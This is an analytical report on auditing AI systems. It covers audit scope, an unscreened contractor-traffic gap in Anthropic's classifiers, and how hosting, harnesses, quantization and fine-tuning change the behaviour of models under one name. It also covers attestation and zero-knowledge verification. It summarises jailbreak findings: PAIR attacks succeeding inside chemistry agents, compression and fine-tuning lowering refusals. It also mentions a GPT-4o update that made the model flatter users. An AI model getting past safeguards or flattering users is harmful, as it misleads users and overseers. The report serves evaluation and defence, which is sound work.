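A dispute over hiring software shows how an accurate audit can end up supporting a claim it didn't test. HireVue sells software that employers use to assess job applicants, partly through recorded video interviews. Critics had objected to the software's analysis of applicants' faces. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis, and in the same announcement it publicised an audit by ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue quoted the auditors' conclusion that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

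ORCAA's audit covered only HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, such as applicants straight from university. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected that it could not show that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. It did not cover the products that critics had complained about, which were facial analysis and the assessments that predicted how well an applicant would perform as an employee.

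HireVue also had a reasonable case. It disclosed which use ORCAA had examined, and let people download the report from its website if they accepted its terms. Starting with a ready-made product made sense because one audit could be relevant to many employers. HireVue was also abandoning facial analysis, so an audit of that feature would have had limited use for future customers.

Engler was still right about what the audit could support. An applicant who had taken an assessment with facial analysis could not learn from ORCAA's audit whether that assessment had been fair. But a reader who saw the auditors' conclusion next to the news about facial analysis could easily assume that ORCAA had cleared facial analysis too. HireVue could have prevented this by stating the audit's scope in the same sentence as the conclusion: "ORCAA found that our ready-made assessments for early-career applicants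 work as advertised."

An AI developer could make the same mistake more easily, because one product name can cover several models. If an auditor approves the release process for Tern 2, the developer should not cite that audit when a customer asks about Tern 2 Mini, unless the auditor examined Mini or checked that it went through the same process.

### When a good result hides a bad system

The main objection to assessing developers is that a company can have good practices overall and one dangerous system. Anthropic's February report turned out to be an example. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company ran contractors' chats with its models, 133 million of them according to The Next Web, without the classifiers that screen for help with biological weapons. While this gap was open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", apparently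 without knowing about the gap. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company retroactively revised the rating, though to no higher than "low".

The February method was good in principle. Anthropic chose the most capable model under each level of protection, but it assumed that traffic under the stronger level actually had that protection. A release test of Opus 4.6 through the public app would also have missed the gap, since customers' chats went through the classifiers. The case counts against trusting a company-level rating too readily, but it doesn't favour testing models one at a time.

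To reduce this danger, auditors can start with an inventory, which for AI has to list configurations and access routes as well as model names. Anthropic's February inventory listed models and the services through which customers reached them, but had no separate entry for contractors. Contractors used a different model instance from the public one, even if the weights were identical.

Auditors can then choose which entries to test. They should test the systems that look riskiest, plus some drawn at random because the list of risky systems reflects what the company already worries about. Random choice alone isn't enough for a small fleet. If one of Tern's nine systems is bad, a random sample of three will miss it two times out of three.

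When auditors find a problem or can't get enough evidence, they can change their opinion. ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions in financial audits, provides three kinds, which would translate to AI roughly as follows:

| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | What it might look like for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | There is a serious problem or gap in the evidence, but a confined one | "Except for the staff research tool, which we could not examine, the developer's systems met its release rules." |
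| Adverse | The evidence shows serious and widespread problems | "The developer's systems did not meet its release rules." |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence, and the effect could be serious and widespread | "We could not obtain a complete list of systems, so we give no opinion." |

A qualified opinion resolves much of the objection, because it stops a good overall result from covering the system the auditor could not check. Its value depends on the company publishing the exception as prominently as the conclusion.

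Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite the auditing standard ISA 705 as a precedent. That standard is milder. An auditor who lacks evidence normally qualifies the opinion or gives none, without presuming that the missing records would have revealed a problem. The milder rule seems better for AI too, because a developer may have legitimate security reasons for withholding a system, and a statement that the auditor could not examine it is accurate and warns readers clearly.

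None of these methods helps with a system that nobody has thought to list, so auditors also compare records that a company keeps for different purposes. An auditor might have found Anthropic's gap, which lasted about eleven months, by comparing the number of chats the company's models answered with the number its classifiers screened.

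## How much systems under one name differ

Systems with the same name differ by anything from no measurable amount to 80 percentage points, depending on what changed and what the testers measured. Most of the good measurements are of capability, such as skill at maths or hacking. Safety measurements are scarcer, come mostly from small models, and often conflict on whether a change makes a model refuse more or less.

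### The same weights at different hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama and sell access to it. Some hosts save money by storing the weights at lower precision, and others watermark the model's output or use a slightly different set-up. Customers see only the answers. Even the French government's site for comparing chatbots can't rule out that some of its suppliers use lower precision without disclosing it, according to *compar:IA* (2026).

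Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to detect such changes from the answers alone. One unusual answer proves nothing, because a model chooses its words partly at random. Their test therefore compares two collections of answers:

1. The tester sends the same 25 prompts, about ten times each, to the host and to a copy of the original weights.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character.
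3. The tester checks whether two answers from the same source match more closely than two answers from different sources.
4. To see how large a gap chance alone produces, the tester repeats the calculation on pairs of collections that both came from the original weights.

Suppose two answers from the original weights match at *a* positions on average, two answers from the host match at *b*, and an answer from the original weights matches one from the host at *c*. The distance between the sources is *a* + *b* − 2*c*. If the host serves the original model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If *a* and *b* are both 12 and *c* is 8, the distance is 8, and the tester checks how often chance would produce a distance that large.

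In trials on models the researchers had altered themselves, the test detected a typical alteration about 77 per cent of the time. It detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision much less often, so a pass is only moderate evidence that a host has not altered the model.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one host) from nine companies selling four Llama models. They counted a departure only if the answers differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 endpoints departed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no host saw the results before publication.)

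These figures are more than two years old. A failed test also doesn't show the cause. *DiFR* (2025), which includes a small audit of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, warns that the cause may be heavy compression or a harmless choice, such as a different chat template. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the same test to unofficial resellers, adds that a pass applies only to the prompts tested.

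More recent work measures how much the differences matter for performance. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena* (a different Gao), compared 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Overall quality ranged from 73.8 to 78.6 out of 100. The six endpoints with reduced precision scored about nine points lower on a maths competition than the thirteen with full precision, but quick general-knowledge tests showed no gap. A host that checked its copy with such a test would have missed the loss. (The paper gives the largest gap between endpoints on the maths competition as both 9.5 and 12.5 points, so its figures need some caution.)

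A five-point spread is small compared with the 36-point gap between two hosts in *IB²*. Li, He and colleagues, who run a service that measures hosts, also found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) that hosts of one model differ in speed, error handling and how much text they accept. They do not claim that the hosts return equally good answers. Text limits could also affect safety, because a host that silently drops the start of a long conversation may drop the operator's safety instructions with it.

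Some evidence suggests that the service around a model can strongly affect refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent identical biology prompts to models from several companies and found refusal rates up to 94.5 percentage points apart, with the high rates concentrated at Anthropic. Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same "safety policy" code, so the study attributes them to the access route rather than the weights. That reading is reasonable, but the study compared different models. To know how much Anthropic's filters add, we would need to test the same Claude model with and without them.

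### Harness and reasoning effort

A harness can change a score more than any of these hosting differences. On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the lower score came from its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from a "Provider Adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

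| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort. The harness accounts for 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Effort greatly affects the score in the Standard harness but barely affects it in the other, so a reader can't correct a score for one setting without knowing the others.

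In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised an earlier model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent; that model was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra showed a larger effect.

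Some news coverage then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had published the same comparison without a caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol.

Harnesses affect scores on tests of dangerous skills as well as on puzzles. AISI spent two weeks improving the system prompt, tools and design of an agent built on one leading model, and the agent's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved harness also reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the compute a basic one needed. Ten extra points would put the earlier Tern checkpoint that scored 47 over its danger threshold of 50.

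A harness can also weaken refusals. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) placed ordinary models inside agents built for chemistry and drug research, then attacked them with PAIR, a method in which another model keeps rewording a harmful request. On its own, GPT-5.5 refused 80 per cent of the time, and the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time. Inside two chemistry agents, it refused only 6 and 8 per cent of the time, and the attack's success rate was 60 per cent in both.

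One of the same agents had the opposite effect on the older GPT-5.2. Refusals rose from 10 to 40 per cent, and successful attacks fell from 56 to 36 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run on 50 requests, which is enough to establish the fall for GPT-5.5 but not the smaller changes. A developer that tested its model only in a chat window couldn't have predicted either result.

The study also shows that refusal rates alone can mislead. When researchers put harmful requests directly to GPT-6 Luna inside a drug-research agent, refusals fell from 46.0 to 8.7 per cent, but harmful answers didn't increase. The model may have given useless or evasive answers instead.

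### Reduced precision

Developers usually release open weights at 16-bit precision. Copies for phones and laptops often use four bits, which means rounding each weight to one of sixteen values. Third parties often make these copies, and may check only that they still answer ordinary questions well.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested what the rounding does to refusals in three models of three to four billion parameters. In one test, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. In the other, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and began its own reply. The results differed by model:

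- Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often after rounding, in 24.2 per cent of cases instead of 18.0 per cent. On human labels the increase was larger, at about 19 points, but very uncertain.
- Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, 34.8 per cent instead of 45.0 per cent. It also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.
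- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then altered the weights of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B at random, by the same overall amount as the rounding. The effects went in both directions and averaged close to zero. When Kaya scaled the real rounding errors up or down, the change in behaviour grew or shrank with them. So these shifts depended on which way the individual weights happened to round. Readers can infer little about refusals from the label "4-bit", so someone has to test the particular file.

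The 8-bit copies worded most replies differently from the original model, and the verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful answers didn't change significantly. A test of a host can therefore detect that its answers differ from the original model's even when its rate of harmful answers is about the same.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports larger drops in refusals. It examined 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models of up to about seven billion parameters. In ten combinations, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers held roughly steady or improved. The 68-point drop was in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score improved. A developer that tested safety only if the quality results looked wrong would probably have approved that copy.

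Both studies include Llama 3.2 3B, and their results for it barely agree:

| Method of making the 4-bit copy | Change in refusals of harmful requests (Kadadekar) | Change in compliance with jailbreaks (Kaya) |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | Down 22.7 points | Up 1.0 point, not significant |
| GPTQ | Down 20.9 points | Down 5.2 points |
| Q4_K_M | No more than 2.7 points in any of the six models | Up 2.5 points, not significant |

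With GPTQ, the model became much less safe in one study and slightly safer in the other. Both results could be correct, because the studies used different prompts and separately made GPTQ files. Scoring is a weakness in both studies. AI judges scored all of Kadadekar's answers and most of Kaya's, and Kaya was the only person who labelled replies by hand. I trust the general lesson, that each copy needs its own test, more than any single figure in the table.

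The choice of model can affect refusal rates more than numerical precision does. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five models running at 16 bits refused between 10.2 and 74.9 per cent of harmful medical requests, and quantization changed no model's rate by as much as that range. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3 per cent at 16 bits to 30.7 per cent at four bits, although it kept its accuracy on medical questions better than the other models did.

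Hosts can also save memory by reducing the precision of a model's cache, its working record of the conversation, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that overall refusal rates changed by less than five percentage points with a 4-bit cache. With a 2-bit cache, Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests fell from 72.8 to 13.4 per cent.

A model's overall refusal rate can stay steady while its responses to individual requests change. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B complied with about a fifth of the requests it had previously refused, but it also refused others it had previously answered, so the overall rate stayed almost level. Such changes matter to an attacker who wants one particular answer. A transcript of a refusal at full precision is therefore weak evidence of how the model would treat the same request on a cheaper service.

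### Fine-tuning

Businesses often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own data, and may keep using the original name. Anthropic assumed in its February risk report that such versions are about as capable as the originals. Even if they are, claims about which requests they refuse need separate evidence.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two collections of ordinary questions and answers unrelated to safety. They saved 150 checkpoints and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. For all four combinations of model and human-written data, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled.

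Fraser and colleagues also repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through the data, one version of the Llama model fulfilled 73 per cent of the unsafe requests and another 82 per cent. Random variation in the answers explains part of that gap. Still, two companies could use the same training procedure, describe their models identically and get noticeably different safety scores.

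When the researchers instead trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, harmful compliance rose far less. This suggests that the larger increase came mostly from the new content rather than from the process of fine-tuning.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), a team that included three of the same researchers, later qualified the result in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models on five tasks and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks. Safety generally worsened early in training and then recovered. The two models with eight billion parameters finished about as harmful as they began, one smaller model became safer, and only Llama 3.2 1B ended up worse on average.

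The follow-up also found that some of the apparent harm came from the scoring. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous request with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of those answers as unsafe. Results depended on which benchmark and which judge the researchers used. So fine-tuning doesn't always make a model unsafe, but a company that fine-tunes Tern 2 can't rely on Tern 2's refusal scores. It should run its own test and have a person read a sample of the answers.

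### Three runs out of ten, then six

Two checkpoints that share the name Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, seem to differ in ability. In April 2026, the earlier checkpoint completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in three of ten runs. In May, a newer checkpoint completed the same attack in six of ten, which doesn't necessarily mean it was twice as good.

These counts are too small to establish any difference. Between them, the checkpoints succeeded nine times in 20 runs. If they were equally able, the nine successes would fall at random between two groups of ten, and the probability of exactly three in the April group would be

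C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 25,200 / 167,960 ≈ 0.15,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Adding the probabilities of every split at least as uneven, in either direction, gives about 0.37. (This is a two-sided Fisher exact test.) Two equally good checkpoints would therefore produce a gap this large more than a third of the time.

The counts also do not show that the checkpoints were equal. The April result is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and the May result with about 26 to 88 per cent. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes in ten runs to pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. If AISI had run each checkpoint thirty times, the same success rates of 30 and 60 per cent would have passed it, with a p-value of about 0.04.

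The newer checkpoint completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which proves that it could do so but is weaker evidence that the April checkpoint couldn't. Even if the April checkpoint had failed all ten attempts, the probability of a difference at least that large would be about 0.21 if both had the same success rate. Two results in the same direction make a real improvement plausible, but the counts alone are not enough to support a headline about rapid progress.

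### Changes behind an unchanged name

In the Mythos case, AISI told readers that there were two checkpoints, but users of a commercial service may not be told when the model behind a name changes. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users but kept the same name.

OpenAI said in May that its usual tests and its trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. Users would have known from a new version number that something had changed, but not what, because OpenAI hadn't measured it.

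A service can also change which model answers. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages in ChatGPT, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model even if the user had chosen a different model. The switch applied message by message, so someone talking to GPT-4o could get one reply from a reasoning model and the next from GPT-4o. OpenAI said it did this because its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

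This kind of routing may well make the app safer, but it complicates any claim about GPT-4o. Testers who used OpenAI's API might conclude that distressed app users get worse replies than they actually do, while testers who used the app might credit GPT-4o with replies that another model wrote. Both groups could report their results accurately under the name "GPT-4o" and reach different conclusions.

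Some changes are accidents. The same month, Anthropic described three faults that had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September, although it had not meant to change the models:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour.
- A configuration error occasionally made the model produce characters that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese ones in an English answer.
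- A fault in the software that compiles code for Anthropic's chips interfered with how the model chose its next word.

The routing error affected customers unevenly. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Anthropic admitted that its own evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting. An outside tester could have run a careful evaluation that August, recorded the correct model name and date, and still measured a faulty service.

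None of these accounts covers how much the faults changed the rate of harmful answers. They concern quality, and a fault that makes a model write worse code might raise, lower or not change its refusal rate.

### What seems to carry across versions

Knowledge and skills carry over best between systems with the same name, at least as a lower bound, unless the developer has compressed the model or trained it to forget them. A poor harness can hide a skill, as it did for Astra, but doesn't remove it from the weights.

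A family's general level of caution may also carry over from one generation to the next. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance vary less within model families than between them, even across several generations. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, harmful compliance stayed below 0.12 per cent from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. The study suggests that one snapshot is reasonably representative of models with similar safety training.

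That is the best support here for letting one result stand for a family, and it is plausible because a developer tends to reuse its training methods. But when every score is close to zero, a test can't reveal much difference between systems. It is also weak evidence of how they would hold up against determined attackers, and that resistance seems to carry over poorly from one setup to another. GPT-5.5 resisted nearly every PAIR attack on its own, but most of them succeeded when it ran inside a chemistry agent.

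A reader also cannot infer a model's resistance to attack from its capability. AISI found almost no relationship between the two, with capability accounting for about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. It also found that experts needed much more time to jailbreak one model for biological misuse than for other kinds of misuse. The claim "Tern 2 resists jailbreaks" could therefore be true for biological misuse and false for fraud, even if both were tested at the same time in the same configuration.

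Differences in tendencies such as flattery or deception are harder to judge, because few developers publish repeated measurements of them across versions. The GPT-4o update and the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 suggest that further training can change these tendencies quickly. Two episodes are too few to show how often this happens, and both became public because the behaviour was bad enough to notice.

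The evidence on safety is thinnest for the large models that most people use. The studies of precision and fine-tuning mostly used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which may lose their safety training more easily than larger ones. The comparisons of ordinary hosts measured text, maths, code and speed, but not refusals.

Researchers could fill part of that gap cheaply by sending a few hundred harmful requests to each of the 19 endpoints that serve gpt-oss-120B, repeating each request several times, and publishing the refusal rates with each host's stated precision and filters. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's audits cost less than a dollar per endpoint for each set of prompts, so the main expense would probably be paying people to check the answers.

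## What can be verified when the system is not named

Someone who reads that an unnamed AI system can carry out a cyberattack may want to check three different things:

- whether any system can really do it
- whether the developer's other systems are unable to do it
- whether the system that the testers examined is the one people use now

One example is enough to show that some system has an ability, but showing that no other system has it requires a complete list of the others. Matching a test to a live service requires a way to tell whether both use the same system. People can do all of this without a public name, but it usually takes more work, and fewer people can check the result.

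### Confirming that a witness exists

Outsiders can sometimes confirm an existential claim (that at least one AI system can do something) without learning anything about the original test. For example, if the claim is that an AI system can complete a certain attack, and a researcher gets Tern 2 to complete it, the claim is true whichever system the first testers used. This doesn't work for a claim about a developer's internal systems, because outsiders can't run them.

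The evaluator might publish a transcript instead, but this wouldn't prove the claim, because readers can't tell from a transcript whether a model produced it unaided. A long transcript from an unnamed public model may also reveal which model it was. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which a classifier correctly identified, about 98 per cent of the time, which of several models had written a text.

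The more common solution is for a reviewer to learn the system's identity and publicly vouch for the result. The value of this depends on what the developer lets the reviewer see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three access levels. These describe what the developer provides, whereas the assurance levels described earlier measure how much an auditor takes on trust. The statements in the right-hand column are invented examples.

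| Level | What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer might say about an unnamed system |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The ability to send requests and read the answers, plus the system prompt, a list of safeguards and brief statements about the developer's own tests | "We saw this system complete the attack." |
| AL2 | Also some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, the ability to fine-tune it, and the developer's test methods and sample sizes | "The system refused at first, but completed the attack after we fine-tuned it." |
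| AL3 | Also full access to the model's internal workings, and the developer's complete test reports and attack transcripts | "The system failed, the developer's records agree, and we looked inside the model for hidden ability." |

AL1 is often enough to verify an existential claim, since the reviewer needs to see only one success. Deeper access is more useful when the system fails, because it helps the reviewer find abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal.

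Reviewers also need time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer review also gives the developer more time to change the model before release. Even a reviewer with AL3 access may work through an interface to the developer's servers, and then depends on the developer to say which weights are producing the responses.

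### Ruling out a property in a whole group

Suppose a developer has *N* systems, *K* of them can carry out the attack, and an auditor tests *n* chosen at random. If the test always works, the chance that the auditor misses all *K* is

C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

which is the number of ways to choose only harmless systems, divided by the number of ways to choose any *n* systems. With 40 systems, four of them dangerous, and ten tests, this comes to (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30 per cent. If only one system is dangerous, the auditor misses it 75 per cent of the time.

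| Systems tested, out of 40 | Chance of missing the only dangerous system | Chance of missing all four dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 30% |
| 20 | 50% | 5% |
| 30 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 38 | 5% | 0% |

Random sampling is a good way to discover a common problem, but it can easily miss a rare one. If only one of the 40 systems is dangerous, an auditor has to test 38 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, which is almost as much work as testing all 40.

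The auditor can do all of this with the systems numbered 1 to 40 instead of named, provided that the developer fixes the list before the draw and the auditor makes the draw. If the developer chooses the ten, or can swap entries after the draw, the formula no longer applies.

A second calculation applies to the tests on each system. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it handles 300 independent requests without failing is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so an auditor who sees no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at most about 1 per cent. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), which studies when engineers can trust a model's predictions in place of laboratory work, also gives about 300 audit rounds for this level of assurance.

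A failure rate of 1 per cent would still mean 10,000 failures in a million requests. The result also covers only one of the 40 systems. An auditor who wanted the same assurance about all of them would need 300 runs on each, or 12,000 in total.

The requests also have to resemble the ones the system will face. In some experiments in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, a guarantee that held for randomly chosen designs failed in up to 99 per cent of cases once the procedure picked the design with the best predicted result. An attacker searches for the request most likely to work on an AI system, so a low failure rate on random requests doesn't limit what they can achieve.

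Evaluators who keep systems anonymous sometimes combine the results, which can hide a system that fails far more often than the rest. Suppose nine systems never fail and a tenth fails 10 per cent of the time. If they receive equal traffic, the average failure rate is 1 per cent. If the tenth system handled only 1 per cent of the traffic, the average would fall to 0.1 per cent, although that system would still fail just as often for anyone who reached it. The evaluator can avoid this by listing the ten results under code letters, or at least publishing the worst result.

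### From a commitment to the live service

A customer may want to know that the system answering today is the one that passed a test, even if the developer won't say what it is. With the right hardware, this takes four steps:

1. The developer makes a commitment. It runs the model's weights and configuration through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if a single weight changed. The developer publishes the string. It can also combine the strings for 40 systems into one that fixes the whole list.
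2. The developer and the evaluator load the model and the test into a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts its memory so that the computer's owner can't read or alter what is inside.
3. The hardware signs a statement that a model with this hash received this score on this test. The evaluator adds the statement to a public log.
4. When a customer connects, the serving machine provides an attestation of what it is running. The customer's software compares the hash with the one in the log.

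If the hashes match, the customer has reached the tested system, even if they know it only as a string of characters. The hash has to cover the system prompt and the classifiers as well as the weights. Otherwise the developer could switch off the classifiers and still produce a match.

Evaluators could use the first step today without special hardware. When AISI wrote about "Model B", it could have hashed the model's name and version together with a long random string and published the hash. Once the model was retired, AISI could reveal the name, version and random string, and anyone could confirm that it had not changed its answer. Without the random string, a reader could identify the model by hashing the names and versions of all the likely models and seeing which one matched.

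In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of all four steps on Amazon's cloud. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in an enclave on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The enclave used ordinary processors rather than GPUs, the chips that normally run large models. It also had too little memory for the full model, so they used a 4-bit copy.

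The prototype worked, but it produced only 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues list, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and 12 cents on a GPU, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. The paper's lower figure of 21.7 times compares a GPU with an ordinary processor outside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

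Their design also lets a developer test a compressed copy and serve the full model. The enclave certifies that the copy was compressed from the full model, and the customer sees the copy's score as a proxy for the full model's. The signature proves which file the developer compressed but does not show that the two models behave alike. Their toxicity scores were close in this case, at 2.4 per cent for the 4-bit copy and 2.6 per cent for the original, but in other studies some 4-bit copies refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals did.

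Newer hardware has removed much of the slowdown from running small models in an enclave. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100, a GPU with enclave support. With 64 requests at once, the enclave reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, a loss of less than 3 per cent. With one request at a time the loss was 15 per cent, but commercial services normally handle many at once.

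### A commercial model in an enclave

In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* what they believe is the first test of this kind to protect both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's private questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unused prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts. A 2024 pilot with AISI and Anthropic had used the much older GPT-2 and five test questions.

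The enclave protects the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators. But each side also brings code that it may want to keep secret, and secret code could copy the other side's data and send it out. Each side can therefore hide parts of its code as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside the enclave.

Google couldn't fully meet this condition. Rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code remained uninspected, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Enclaves depend on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user, and in this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model. Ristea and Mavroudis, who earlier tracked OpenAI's changing serving codes, warn that attestation gives no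 protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

The test is still an advance, particularly for evaluators who want to keep their questions out of training data. Customers can't use it to verify which model they are using, because the parties shut the enclave down after the test. To extend the check to customers, Google would also have to serve the model from enclaves and let customers see the attestations.

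Customers of the largest developers can't yet get attested answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, found in September that Google rents out enclaves but doesn't offer attested answers through its ordinary Gemini service, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service.

Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to run large models inside secure enclaves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls running them entirely inside enclaves impractical, because memory is limited and performance is slower. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 per cent and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort. But the low overheads come from models that fit on one GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues list support for these as future work.

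### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true, without revealing the secret information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that some system on a committed list meets a threshold without saying which:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its list of 40 models.
2. The evaluator fixes the questions, the scoring program and the threshold, say 50 per cent.
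3. The developer picks a model that it believes will pass, runs the test, and produces a proof that the model is on the list, that its weights produced the answers, and that the scoring program gives those answers at least 50 per cent.
4. Anyone can run a program that accepts or rejects the proof.

If the program accepts, the list contains a witness. The developer could also support a universal claim by proving that each of the 40 models scores below 50 per cent, but that would be less convincing, because a better harness might have raised their scores.

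South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built most of what this requires in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (a zkSNARK is a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof). Their software converts a model into a form suitable for proofs, proves that the model produced each of its answers on a test, and bundles the results with a hash of the model's weights. The weights stay secret but the hash is public, so readers can tell when two results come from the same model. A developer that wanted to hide that connection would have to prove that the hash is on the list instead of publishing it. The proof also reveals the model's general architecture, which would identify the system if it were the only one of its type on the list.

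Customers can use the same method to check a live service, by challenging the provider to prove that the tested model produced a suspicious answer. South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately and supply the proof later, so that nobody has to wait. Random challenges are effective against a provider that cheats often. If it uses a cheaper model for 10 per cent of answers, 50 random challenges have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of all missing the substitution.

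The obstacle in 2024 was the time and computing resources each proof required. The largest language model South and colleagues reported had 250,000 parameters (the numbers in its weights), while a small chatbot today has tens of thousands of times as many. One proof took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key, and a language model needs a separate proof for each token it writes. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take more than six days unless several computers shared the work.

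Proofs of inference have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, and compared it with a faster method of its own. *Sable* (2026), published in November, compares its speed with those of zkLLM and another recent system, FlashProve.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
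| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
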